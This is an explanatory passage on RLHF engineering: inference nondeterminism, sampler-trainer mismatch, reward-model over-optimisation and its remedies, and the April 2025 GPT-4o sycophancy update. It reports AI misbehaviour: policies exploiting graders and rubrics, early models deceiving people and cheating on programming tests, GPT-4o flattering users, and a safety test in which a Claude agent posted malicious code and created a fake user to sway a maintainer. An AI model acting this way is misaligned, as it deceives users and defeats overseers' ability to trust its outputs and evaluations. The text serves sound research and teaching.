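A different prompt can recover some of the lost variety. In verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues describe, the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. In poems by Tülu 3, a measure of variety fell from 45% in the base model to 21% after imitation training and 11% after DPO, and verbalized sampling brought it back to about 30%. People who compared pairs of jokes from several models rated their dissimilarity at 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 4 with verbalized sampling, up from 1.8 with ordinary prompts. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training can't solve the problem alone, but they tested only switching off the model's reasoning, which restored almost no variety.

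Zhang and colleagues found no loss of factual accuracy with their method. Even so, the shop would do better to use it for the wording of an apology than for its returns terms, because at most one of five different answers about the terms could be right.

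## Why do outputs differ with randomness switched off, and does that disturb training?

At a temperature of zero, a model always takes the most likely token, yet it often gives different answers to the same question. The token probabilities vary from one request to the next because computers round numbers and the order of the arithmetic changes. These differences are usually tiny, but they can change an answer and have made reinforcement learning runs collapse.

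### Rounding depends on the order

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits, and round the result of every operation. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in a 4-bit format whose only positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Adding 0.5, 0.5 and 2 from left to right gives 1 and then the correct total, 3. Adding them from right to left gives 2.5 first, which the format can't store, so the computer rounds it to 2. Adding the remaining 0.5 gives 2.5 again, so the final total is also rounded to 2. Language models usually run in finer formats, but they perform billions of operations for every token.

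Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that when a graphics processor repeated the same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit. This shows that the main cause of differing outputs isn't the one commonly given, that the processor adds numbers in parallel in an order that depends on which core finishes first.

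The batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, varies with demand. When many requests arrive, each core can compute a whole sum by itself. When only a few arrive, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and combines their subtotals, which changes the order of addition. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at the time.

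A computation is batch-invariant if a request gets exactly the same result at every batch size. The lab achieved this by rewriting the operations that sum long lists of numbers so that they always add in the same order.

### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant computation, all 1,000 answers were identical.

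This made generation slower. In a separate test on a model with 8 billion parameters, generating 1,000 short answers took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 with a better version of one operation. The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, then built a faster deterministic mode. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, it is about 34% slower than normal on average with the two faster of its three attention implementations. In sets of 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced one. Because of the slowdown, the developers recommend the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

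SGLang's mode also works at temperatures above zero. The user supplies a number called a seed, which fixes the random draws, so the same request with the same seed always gets the same answer. Different seeds still give different answers, which GRPO needs.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the token probabilities directly. The researchers ran four models 50 times on each of four kinds of processor, varying the other requests that ran alongside. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. The pattern was much the same for every model and processor.

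The softmax explains this. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and rounding raises the score of one by 0.05 relative to the other. A probability of 50% becomes 51.2%, but a probability of 99.9% becomes only 99.905%. At a temperature of zero, the model picks the likelier token, so a shift this small can change its choice only if the two tokens are almost tied. Server load is therefore very unlikely to change the answer of the shop's assistant if the real terms have a probability of 90% at the deciding token, but it might if the real terms and the invented rule are almost equally likely.

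### One model, two programs

Reinforcement learning on language models normally uses one program, the sampler, to generate answers quickly and another, the trainer, to compute the gradients. Both load the same parameters, but they do the arithmetic differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. PPO and GRPO are on-policy in principle, but in practice they train the model on outputs from a slightly different policy.

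The standard correction is to multiply each token's contribution to the update by an importance ratio, the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{trainer}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{sampler}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the assistant is about to state the number of days. The sampler gives "14" and "60" a probability of 50% each, while the trainer gives them 40% and 60%. (Real gaps are usually much smaller.) Dividing the trainer's probability by the sampler's gives a weight of 0.8 for "14" and 1.2 for "60". If 100 samples split evenly, the 50 with "14" then count as 40 and the 50 with "60" count as 60, matching the trainer's probabilities.

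The same example shows why uncorrected errors can build up. Suppose every answer earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. Each sample of "14" raises that token's score by 0.6, and each sample of "60" lowers it by 0.4. These changes would cancel if 40% of samples were "14", as the trainer's probabilities imply. But the sampler produces "14" half the time, so the token's score rises by an average of 0.1 per sample. Marek and Ryabinin call this drift. If the sampler stayed fixed, drift would stop once the trainer's probabilities matched the sampler's. But developers keep copying the trainer's new parameters into the sampler, where rounding errors shift the probabilities again, so the drift continues.

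This is also why supervised fine-tuning can use text from a different model, since its examples don't change as the model learns. Basic DPO also uses a fixed dataset and doesn't need the sampler's probabilities.

Importance ratios correct for drift on average, but a few of them can be very large. If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.1% and the trainer gives it 5%, one sample of that token counts 50 times. The ratio for a whole answer can be much larger because it is the product of the token ratios. An answer of 1,000 tokens with a ratio of 1.01 each would have a ratio of about 21,000. Developers therefore cap the ratios, often at 2 or 3, or discard tokens or answers with extreme values. This makes the updates less noisy but reintroduces some of the bias.

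In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed cap acts mostly on tokens the model is unsure about, because the same disagreement in scores changes those tokens' ratios more. Their cap varies with the trainer's probability for the token, from 1.23 at 90% to 3.07 at 10%. With this cap, three models' average accuracy over five mathematics tests was 1.3 to 3.8 percentage points higher than without correction.

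### Training runs with and without a fix

The experiments in this section used rewards from automatic checks, mostly on mathematics. The mismatch should affect training on a reward model in the same way, since it arises before the answer is scored.

Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model in three ways. When the sampler and trainer gave different probabilities and nothing corrected for the difference, the reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when importance ratios corrected for the difference, and also when the sampler and trainer gave identical probabilities and no correction was used.

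*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a larger test of the same kind, where only the mismatch differed between runs. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with an ordinary sampler improved until about step 280, and then its score on a separate mathematics competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The score reached 0.534 when the sampler matched the trainer exactly. The mismatch can also move individual updates in the wrong direction. Early in another run, 17.3% of sampled tokens became less likely when their advantage was positive, or more likely when it was negative, compared with none when the programs matched.

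Developers can shrink the mismatch by using a more precise number format. Training usually uses BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of sizes but is coarse, so the next number it can store after 1 is about 1.008. In FP16, also a 16-bit format, the next number is about 1.001. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 1,460 mathematics problems that the model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should have approached 100% accuracy. In BF16, uncorrected GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. The best correction reached 95%, and switching to FP16 gave 99%. However, FP16's narrower range could cause trouble in very large models, where large values may overflow.

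Changing the numerical precision may not be enough to prevent collapse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Precision* that training still collapsed with FP16 in their own test, and that most importance corrections only delayed the collapse. The mismatch grew as training went on, but a learning rate ten times smaller kept it low. Because the smaller rate also slows learning, they suggest starting at the full rate and halving it repeatedly after answer length rises suddenly. In their runs, this rise came well before the collapse.

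Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to rounding errors. In these models, a router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, known as experts. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding error can swap one for the other and change much of the computation that follows. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, found that about 10% of routing choices in a 30-billion-parameter model differed between the sampler and trainer. For 94% of tokens, the choice of expert differed in at least one layer.

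They fix this by recording the sampler's choices and replaying them in the trainer. Three GRPO runs without replay crashed at steps 60, 105 and 120, while the matching runs with replay continued to the end at step 180. Replay slowed training by only 3.45%. Adding capped importance ratios brought no clear gain, probably because little mismatch remained. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) notes that such replay also helps when the sampler is running on slightly outdated parameters.

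### When the mismatch matters

Marek and Ryabinin varied the size of the mismatch by storing the sampler's numbers with less and less precision, which also makes generation cheaper. They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model for up to 800 steps, and compared capped importance ratios with their own method, score centering, which subtracts the average push that causes drift. The table shows accuracy on the training problems:

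| Sampler's number format | No correction | Capped ratios | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point | 58% | About the same | About the same |
| The same, with stored context in 4 bits | Collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
| 8-bit integers, with stored context in 4 bits | Below 5% | 12% | 30% |

In the first row the mismatch was negligible for 800 steps, though a longer run might have turned out differently because drift accumulates. When the researchers added artificial errors to a small model's sampler, training with capped ratios stayed stable with the smallest errors but collapsed at about step 180 with larger ones and step 40 with the largest. They think this explains why other teams disagree about the danger. One team's training was stable with 8-bit sampling and a simple correction, while Microsoft's runs diverged even with 16-bit sampling.

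The mismatch is thus least likely to matter in short runs with short answers and small updates, especially in models without expert routing. Heavy compression of the sampler and routing disagreements raise the risk. Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst-case error in the gradient grows with the square of the answer's length, so an answer three times as long could have nine times the error. Developers can log both programs' probabilities to detect a growing mismatch, which Qi and colleagues saw before training collapsed.

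Even a perfect importance correction improves the model as the trainer computes it, but customers get their answers from the sampler. *Sampler Replay* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the sampler as the model to improve. It feeds the sampler's recorded internal values into the trainer so that the gradients fit the sampler better. On a box-pushing puzzle with a heavily compressed sampler, a version that also gives less weight to tokens with a large mismatch scored 55.9%, against 45.6% for score centering. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the two methods reached the same accuracy, but score centering reached it sooner.

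### What repeatable answers would and wouldn't fix

Deterministic inference would let staff check a customer's complaint that the shop's assistant promised a refund within 60 days. With a record of the full request and seed, they could reproduce the answer exactly using the same model, software and hardware. A developer who edited the assistant's instructions and got a different answer could rule out server load as the cause. Researchers can even repeat whole training runs, and LMSYS reports two that produced identical curves. This repeatability makes it much easier to trace a collapse to its cause.

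The repeated answer will still be wrong if the invented rule is the most likely continuation. More precise arithmetic does not supply missing knowledge either. When Qi and colleagues tested one model on a mathematics competition without further training, it scored 29.9% in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in 32-bit precision.

Determinism can also make errors harder to notice. A developer who asks the same question about opened items ten times will get the same answer each time, but customers won't all use the developer's wording. "Can I return an opened item?" and "I've opened it, can it go back?" are different inputs that lead to different output probabilities. The assistant could reliably give the real terms for one and the invented rule for the other. To estimate how often customers get the wrong answer, the developer has to test many wordings.

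## Why does optimising the learned score too far lower real quality?

Even when the sampler and trainer match exactly, training can make a model worse, because the reward model was trained on a limited set of answers. At first, a higher score usually means a better answer. As training continues, more of the increase comes from answers that the reward model scores too highly, until real quality falls while the score keeps rising. This is over-optimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once it is used as a target.

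### The best of many samples

Best-of-n sampling shows the mechanism without any training. It works like rejection sampling, except that the highest-scoring of the n answers goes to the customer instead of into a training set. Suppose 89% of the assistant's answers state the shop's terms plainly, 10% also explain clearly what to do next, and 1% quote a convincing made-up clause. Their real quality is 1, 2 and 0 respectively. The reward model scores the first two kinds correctly but gives the third a 3, because its training comparisons included no made-up clauses and answers that quoted the terms were usually good.

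| Answers to choose from | Clear explanation wins | Made-up clause wins | Average learned score | Average real quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 33% | 4% | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| 16 | 70% | 15% | 1.99 | 1.55 |
| 64 | 53% | 47% | 2.47 | 1.05 |
| 256 | 8% | 92% | 2.92 | 0.15 |

Choosing from more answers, up to about 16, mainly replaces plain answers with clear explanations. Beyond that, few plain answers are left to replace, and answers with the made-up clause increasingly replace the clear explanations. Accuracy can fall even while average quality rises. When average quality peaks, 15% of customers are told about a rule that doesn't exist, compared with 1% at the start.

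An ordinary test of this reward model would barely reveal the problem. Given two random answers, the model picks the wrong one only if exactly one of them contains the made-up clause, which happens in 2% of pairs.

Some errors only slow the improvement. If quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, each extra point of score adds half a point of real quality on average, however many answers there are to choose from. Quality falls only if the errors at the top of the scale outweigh the differences in quality there, as they do with the made-up clause.

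Best-of-n can only select from answers the original model writes. Reinforcement learning changes the model, so an answer that appeared once in a million samples can become common, even though nobody has compared one like it. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), trace the damage to advantages with the wrong sign. An overrated answer such as the made-up clause gets a positive advantage when a correct score would give it a negative one, so the update makes the answer more likely instead of less.

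### A large model in place of people

Finding where quality peaks requires measuring it at many points during training, which would be expensive with human judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

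The researchers measured distance from the reference model as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$ and fitted one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the reference model. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves and $\beta$ describes how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement.

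Setting the slope to zero gives the peak, at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, chosen here only for illustration, the second curve looks like this:

| KL from the reference model | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | 1.52 | 1.71 | 1.79 | 1.66 | 1.11 | 0 |

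The policy has 85% of the possible gain in real quality at a quarter of the KL at which quality peaks. At twice the peak's KL, it has lost only 7% of that gain, but at about seven times the peak's KL, it has lost all of it.

The same KL from the reference model doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n has a KL of at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. Reinforcement learning took a larger KL than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to damage it. The gold score changed with the learned score in a similar way for both methods, so the learned score was a better guide to the damage than KL.

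In this experiment, larger policies performed better overall and gained less from optimisation. The gap between learned and gold scores was about the same for larger and smaller policies, and the gold score peaked at about the same distance, even though a more capable policy might be expected to exploit the reward model more. The models were from 2022, so this may not hold for current ones.

A gold model makes the experiment affordable and gives a consistent standard throughout training. It can show how a policy exploits the difference between two reward models, but not how closely either agrees with people. The gold model had its own errors, and the smaller models may have learned some of them from its labels, in which case part of the rise in gold score wasn't a real improvement. The experiment also leaves out raters who become easier to mislead as the policy changes. The exact peak is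 therefore weak evidence of where human approval, or accuracy, would peak. But the decline also occurs with human judges. In the 2020 work on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred the results of light optimisation and disliked those of heavy optimisation.

### DPO and rubrics

DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward comes from the same limited comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in DPO and related methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those in the dataset. The reinforcement learning curve above fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL. But a quadratic curve in $d$, the form that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the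 reinforcement learning curve, so the data support the rise and fall more firmly than they support any exact formula.

Length was one of the features the models exploited. Smaller models, and those that stayed closer to the reference model, extrapolated more from simple features like length. A policy can still exploit other features when training corrects for length. The correction changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the reference model, but it didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

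Written criteria have the same weakness. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), policies learn to meet the literal wording of a rubric while overall quality falls, and they exploit biases in the judge model that applies it. If the shop's rubric gives a point for quoting the terms, the made-up clause may earn it. One remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random subset of the criteria at each step, so the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* instead repairs faults in the rubric before training. Both approaches still require checking whether the criteria reward the right answers.

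### Stronger penalties and earlier stopping

A stronger KL penalty can prevent the collapse in real quality. In the example with the made-up clause, the formula for the best policy gives an average real quality of 1.16 at a penalty strength of 1, 1.09 at 0.5 and 0.33 at 0.25, compared with 1.09 without training. However, the made-up clause still has the highest reward at every setting.

Gao and colleagues similarly found in their reinforcement learning experiments that the penalty raised the learned score at a given distance from the reference model but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. In that setup, a stronger penalty worked much like stopping earlier, because it helped the policy avoid the decline in gold score without raising its peak.

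Early stopping takes little effort if developers can tell when real quality peaks, but the learned score is still rising at that point, so they need another measure. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested early stopping on two writing tasks by checking progress with a stronger grader every 50 to 100 steps. Training on a weak grader and stopping when the stronger grader's score first declined achieved 8% of the available improvement on one task and 39% on the other. The peak came at very different times in different runs, so a step count that suits one run might be wrong for the next. Stopping in time also matters because over-optimisation proved difficult to reverse.

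### Ensembles and robust optimisation

Another approach is to train several reward models and lower the scores of answers they disagree on. Suppose three models give the made-up clause 5, 3 and 1, and all give the clear explanation a 2. The clause still wins on average, 3 to 2. Subtracting half the variance lowers the clause to 1.67 and leaves the explanation at 2. But this works only if the models disagree. If all three learned that quoted terms are a good sign, they may all give the clause a 3, and it would still win. Ono and colleagues cite earlier research which found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation, but that policies still exploited misleading features when all the reward models agreed on them.

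Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared several remedies under the same conditions. The policy was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and a separate, larger reward model served as the gold standard. The table gives improvements over the untrained policy at each method's best point, averaged over five runs:

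| Method | What it changes | Gold score | Learned score | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Baseline | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | Baseline | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Ensemble average | Averages several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Ensemble with penalty | Also subtracts their disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| BSPO | Discourages unfamiliar answers | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42 |
| InfoRM | Limits what information the reward model keeps | 0.87 | 2.90 | 45 |
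| DRO | Prepares for the worst plausible rewards | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
| DRRO | Limits the worst plausible regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

Real quality peaked later with BSPO and InfoRM than with either baseline, PPO or GRPO, but at a lower level. With the ensembles, it peaked later than with PPO but earlier than with GRPO, and lower than with either. Only DRRO, the researchers' own method, raised the peak, by 13% over GRPO.

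DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) and DRRO both allow for errors in the reward model, up to a chosen total. DRO picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. Suppose two answers have learned scores of 2 and 1, and the scores could be wrong by a total of 2. DRO then ignores the reward model's ranking and gives the answers equal probability, for a worst-case value of 0.5. With a 75/25 split in favour of the higher-scoring answer, that answer could really be worth 0, and the value would be only 0.25.

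DRRO minimises worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same rewards. If the first answer is really worth 4, the even split yields 2.5 and a regret of 1.5, while the 75/25 split yields 3.25 and a regret of 0.75. If the second answer is really worth 3, the 75/25 split yields 2.25 and again a regret of 0.75. No other split has a lower worst-case regret, so DRRO produces the 75/25 split, which hedges but still favours the first answer. In practice, the method adds a small bonus to the rewards in GRPO and needs little extra computation.

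Wang and colleagues prove that DRRO does at least as well as DRO when the reward model ranks the answers correctly. The made-up clause breaks that condition, so the proof does not cover the case that matters most here. The researchers never trained the policy on the gold model's scores, but they did use the gold model to set the size of the expected error and to tune the method. A developer would need some other trustworthy standard to do this. Earlier findings favoured ensembles, so their poor results here may be specific to this small policy and its reward models.

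Ono and colleagues' method, SignCert-PO, instead gives less weight to individual answers whose advantage could easily change sign. It uses the reward model's internal summary of each answer, $h_j$, and the group's average summary, $\bar h$:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}, \qquad \text{weight}_j = 1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}$$

$\Delta_j$ is the smallest change to the reward model's last layer that could flip the sign of the advantage $A_j$, and $\epsilon$ is the size of the errors to guard against. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and two answers both have an advantage of 0.5, an answer at a distance of 1 from the group average keeps 80% of its weight, while one at a distance of 5 has no effect on the update. At greater distances, the weight becomes negative, which reverses the answer's effect on the update.

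The method had the best win rate in most tests on summaries and instruction following, again measured by a gold reward model. It needs no extra reward models or labels. But a made-up clause will keep most of its weight if its internal representation is close to that of a good answer and the reward model scores it highly.

Developers can also update the reward model as the policy changes. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the reward model scores the policy's latest answers, treats those above its own expected score as good and those below as bad, and trains on the clearest cases. Policies trained with the improved reward model won 54.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, up from 51.7%, and 33.9% on Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests, up from 30.2%. The method uses no new labels from people or an outside judge, which saves money on labelling but limits what it can correct.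 A reward model that confidently overrates the made-up clause will label it as good and reinforce its own mistake.

### Refreshing the grader with written comments

Ye and Benton used written comments from an outside judge during training. They designed their method for cases where experts can judge answers well but can't read nearly enough of them. In their experiments, a stronger language model stood in for the expert. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 judged 1,000-word stories by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 judged Claude Haiku 4.5's plans for the first experiment in an AI alignment project. The stronger model wrote a detailed critique of each story or plan, then scored it out of 100.

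The researchers trained the policy on scores from a cheaper grader built from the same model as the policy. For comparison, they also trained policies directly on the expert's scores, using about 100,000 judgements per task. This raised scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for experiment plans, and they treated these gains as 100% of the available improvement.

The researchers first tried putting the expert's guidance into the grader's prompt. The expert model turned ten critiques into a rubric, which the grader applied to new answers. Every 50 steps, the researchers collected 100 expert judgements to check for over-optimisation. If the expert's scores had clearly fallen, they wrote a new rubric from critiques of the policy's latest answers. On stories, this achieved up to 35% of the improvement with about 3,000 expert judgements, roughly 50 times fewer than direct training. They used most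 of these judgements to check for over-optimisation and choose between rubrics, and very few to write the rubrics.

The first new rubric helped, but later ones added little. The policy soon scored close to the maximum again, even though the rubric accounted for its latest faults. On experiment plans, rubrics achieved about 35% of the improvement with one-thirtieth as many judgements, which was no better than using the original grading prompt and stopping early. Giving the grader complete examples of the expert's judgements usually made over-optimisation even faster.

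Fine-tuning the grader to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores worked much better. Here the researchers refreshed it at fixed intervals, using critiques of new answers from the current policy:

| Task | Expert judgements at the start | Added at each refresh | Training steps between refreshes | Improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Stories | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | About 80% |
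| Stories | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Experiment plans | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Experiment plans | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

For stories, the method matched direct training with a third of the expert judgements, or came within about 20% of it with as few as a twentieth. For experiment plans, it achieved the full improvement with a tenth as many. Direct training on stories used about 150,000 judgements, which would take 25,000 hours at ten minutes each. A twentieth of that is 1,250 hours, which is still most of a year's work for one full-time expert.

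The expert's critiques made a large difference. A grader that learned only from the expert's scores, with as much data as in the first row of the table, led to over-optimisation within 200 steps after every refresh. A grader that received only the critiques did as well as one that received both. A score of 40 doesn't show whether a story was incoherent or merely full of clichés, but a critique gives reasons that the grader can apply to stories the expert never saw.

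Refreshing the grader also contributed to the improvement. In one test, the researchers used the grader from each successive refresh to train a new policy from the beginning. Policies trained with the second- and third-round graders achieved the full improvement, but the policy trained with the first grader, which had learned only from the original model's stories, did not. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on the original model's stories, but the later graders agreed with the expert more on stories produced after several hundred steps of training. This supports the idea that over-optimisation comes from answers unlike those the grader has learned to judge.

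Developers couldn't reliably predict the decline from how often the grader agreed with the expert. Better agreement usually meant a better grader, but quality sometimes fell even while the two still agreed more often than chance. An estimate based on their agreement usually predicted further improvement even as the expert's scores were dropping, partly because of sudden failures, such as stories that became far too long or switched language. Choosing the answers that seemed most informative for the expert to judge worked no better than choosing answers at random.

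Even with fine-tuned graders, training on stories became unstable in later rounds with the smaller budgets. When the researchers trained directly on the expert's scores for too long, the stories became repetitive and they had to stop training by hand, which suggests the expert's score was also an imperfect standard. They ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks. Human experts would also have disagreements and blind spots that a single language model doesn't reproduce, so the savings might be smaller with people.

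### What better graders can achieve

In every experiment in this section, the researchers could recognise over-optimisation because they had a better standard than the one they trained on. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, worries about cases where no such standard exists. Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*, reports that in November 2026 Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described RLHF as a temporary fix. They argued that training rewards a model for getting a high score, not for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

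Christiano's example was a safety test earlier in the year in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to a public software project and created a fake user to win over the project's maintainer. The incident shows that a current model can deceive people who stand in the way of its task. It doesn't by itself show that training on human feedback caused the behaviour, or that the model was thinking about its grader. A later section covers evidence for this kind of reward-seeking.

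In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports after a long interview that Christiano expects better graders and fixes for exploited rewards to help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, under control. The experiments above can support the first part of this forecast. They provide much less evidence about the second, since Ye and Benton's expert was stronger than the model it supervised.

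Current methods produce useful gains despite imperfect rewards. All eight methods in the comparison of remedies improved the gold score before it declined. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), a model trained against a fallible reward model wrote summaries that people preferred to those of a much larger model. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes large improvements in the behaviour of the company's models during 2025. Early versions of some models often deceived people or cheated on programming tests. Simple additions to the training data, including examples for the reward model, reduced one kind of harmful behaviour by agents to nearly zero in tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and later models.

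Those results came mainly from automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the result. Leike calls this measure very imperfect, and the incident Christiano described happened after these improvements. Leike also reports little progress on difficult tasks without clear answers, despite research over much of a year. Current methods still depend on people being able to read and understand what the models produce. Without that, Leike warns, developers would be trying to raise a score on a test they couldn't inspect or rely on.

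## What happens when the feedback comes from users of a deployed product?

A popular product can produce far more feedback than a company could buy from annotators. Users ask real questions and react to the current model's answers, so developers don't have to arrange for fresh samples. Several companies now train on thumbs-up clicks, on whether people keep chatting, or on what they type next. But users judge answers to their own questions, react only when they feel like it, and often can't check the answers.

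Users choose which answers to rate, which can skew the training data. Suppose 2% of customers who hear the shop's real terms rate the answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, compared with 10% of those who hear about the invented refund. If 900 of 1,000 answers are correct and 100 are invented, the correct ones get 18 ratings and the invented ones get 10. The invented answers are then 10% of all answers but 36% of the rated ones, and most of their ratings are probably thumbs-up.

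### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that when one user jokingly proposed opening a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

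OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the result. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI reached a firmer conclusion internally, that it had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

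OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights, but the shop's assistant can illustrate the effect. Suppose the primary reward model scores the real terms 1 higher than the invented rule. A second model predicts thumbs-up clicks, which come from 60% of customers who hear the real terms and 90% of those who hear the invented refund, as in the opening section. In log-odds, the usual scale for such a prediction, the invented rule leads by $\ln 6$, or about 1.8. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, the real terms lead by

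$$(1-w) - 1.8\,w$$

This lead disappears when $w$ reaches about 36%. With a $\beta$ of 0.5, the best policy looks like this:

| Weight on thumbs | Share of invented answers | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% | 60.4% |
| 20% | 4.4% | 61.3% |
| 50% | 20% | 65.9% |
| 80% | 57% | 77.0% |

Accuracy starts to fall well before the thumbs signal outweighs the primary one, and approval rises throughout.

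### Why the tests missed it

Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their behaviour with that of everyone else. The GPT-4o update did well in this test. But the A/B metrics include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the test had the same weakness as the new reward. In the table above, the bottom row would win a test that counted thumbs, although most of its answers are wrong. Even the original assistant, with 10% invented answers and 63% approval, would beat the most accurate version.

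The other two metrics gave less independent support than they seemed to. Someone who enjoys flattery may click thumbs-up, choose the flattering answer in a side-by-side comparison and come back the next day, all for the same reason. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run on prepared questions before any user sees the model, also generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

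OpenAI acknowledges that, before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but it maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy in this version. The company released the update anyway because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called that the wrong decision.

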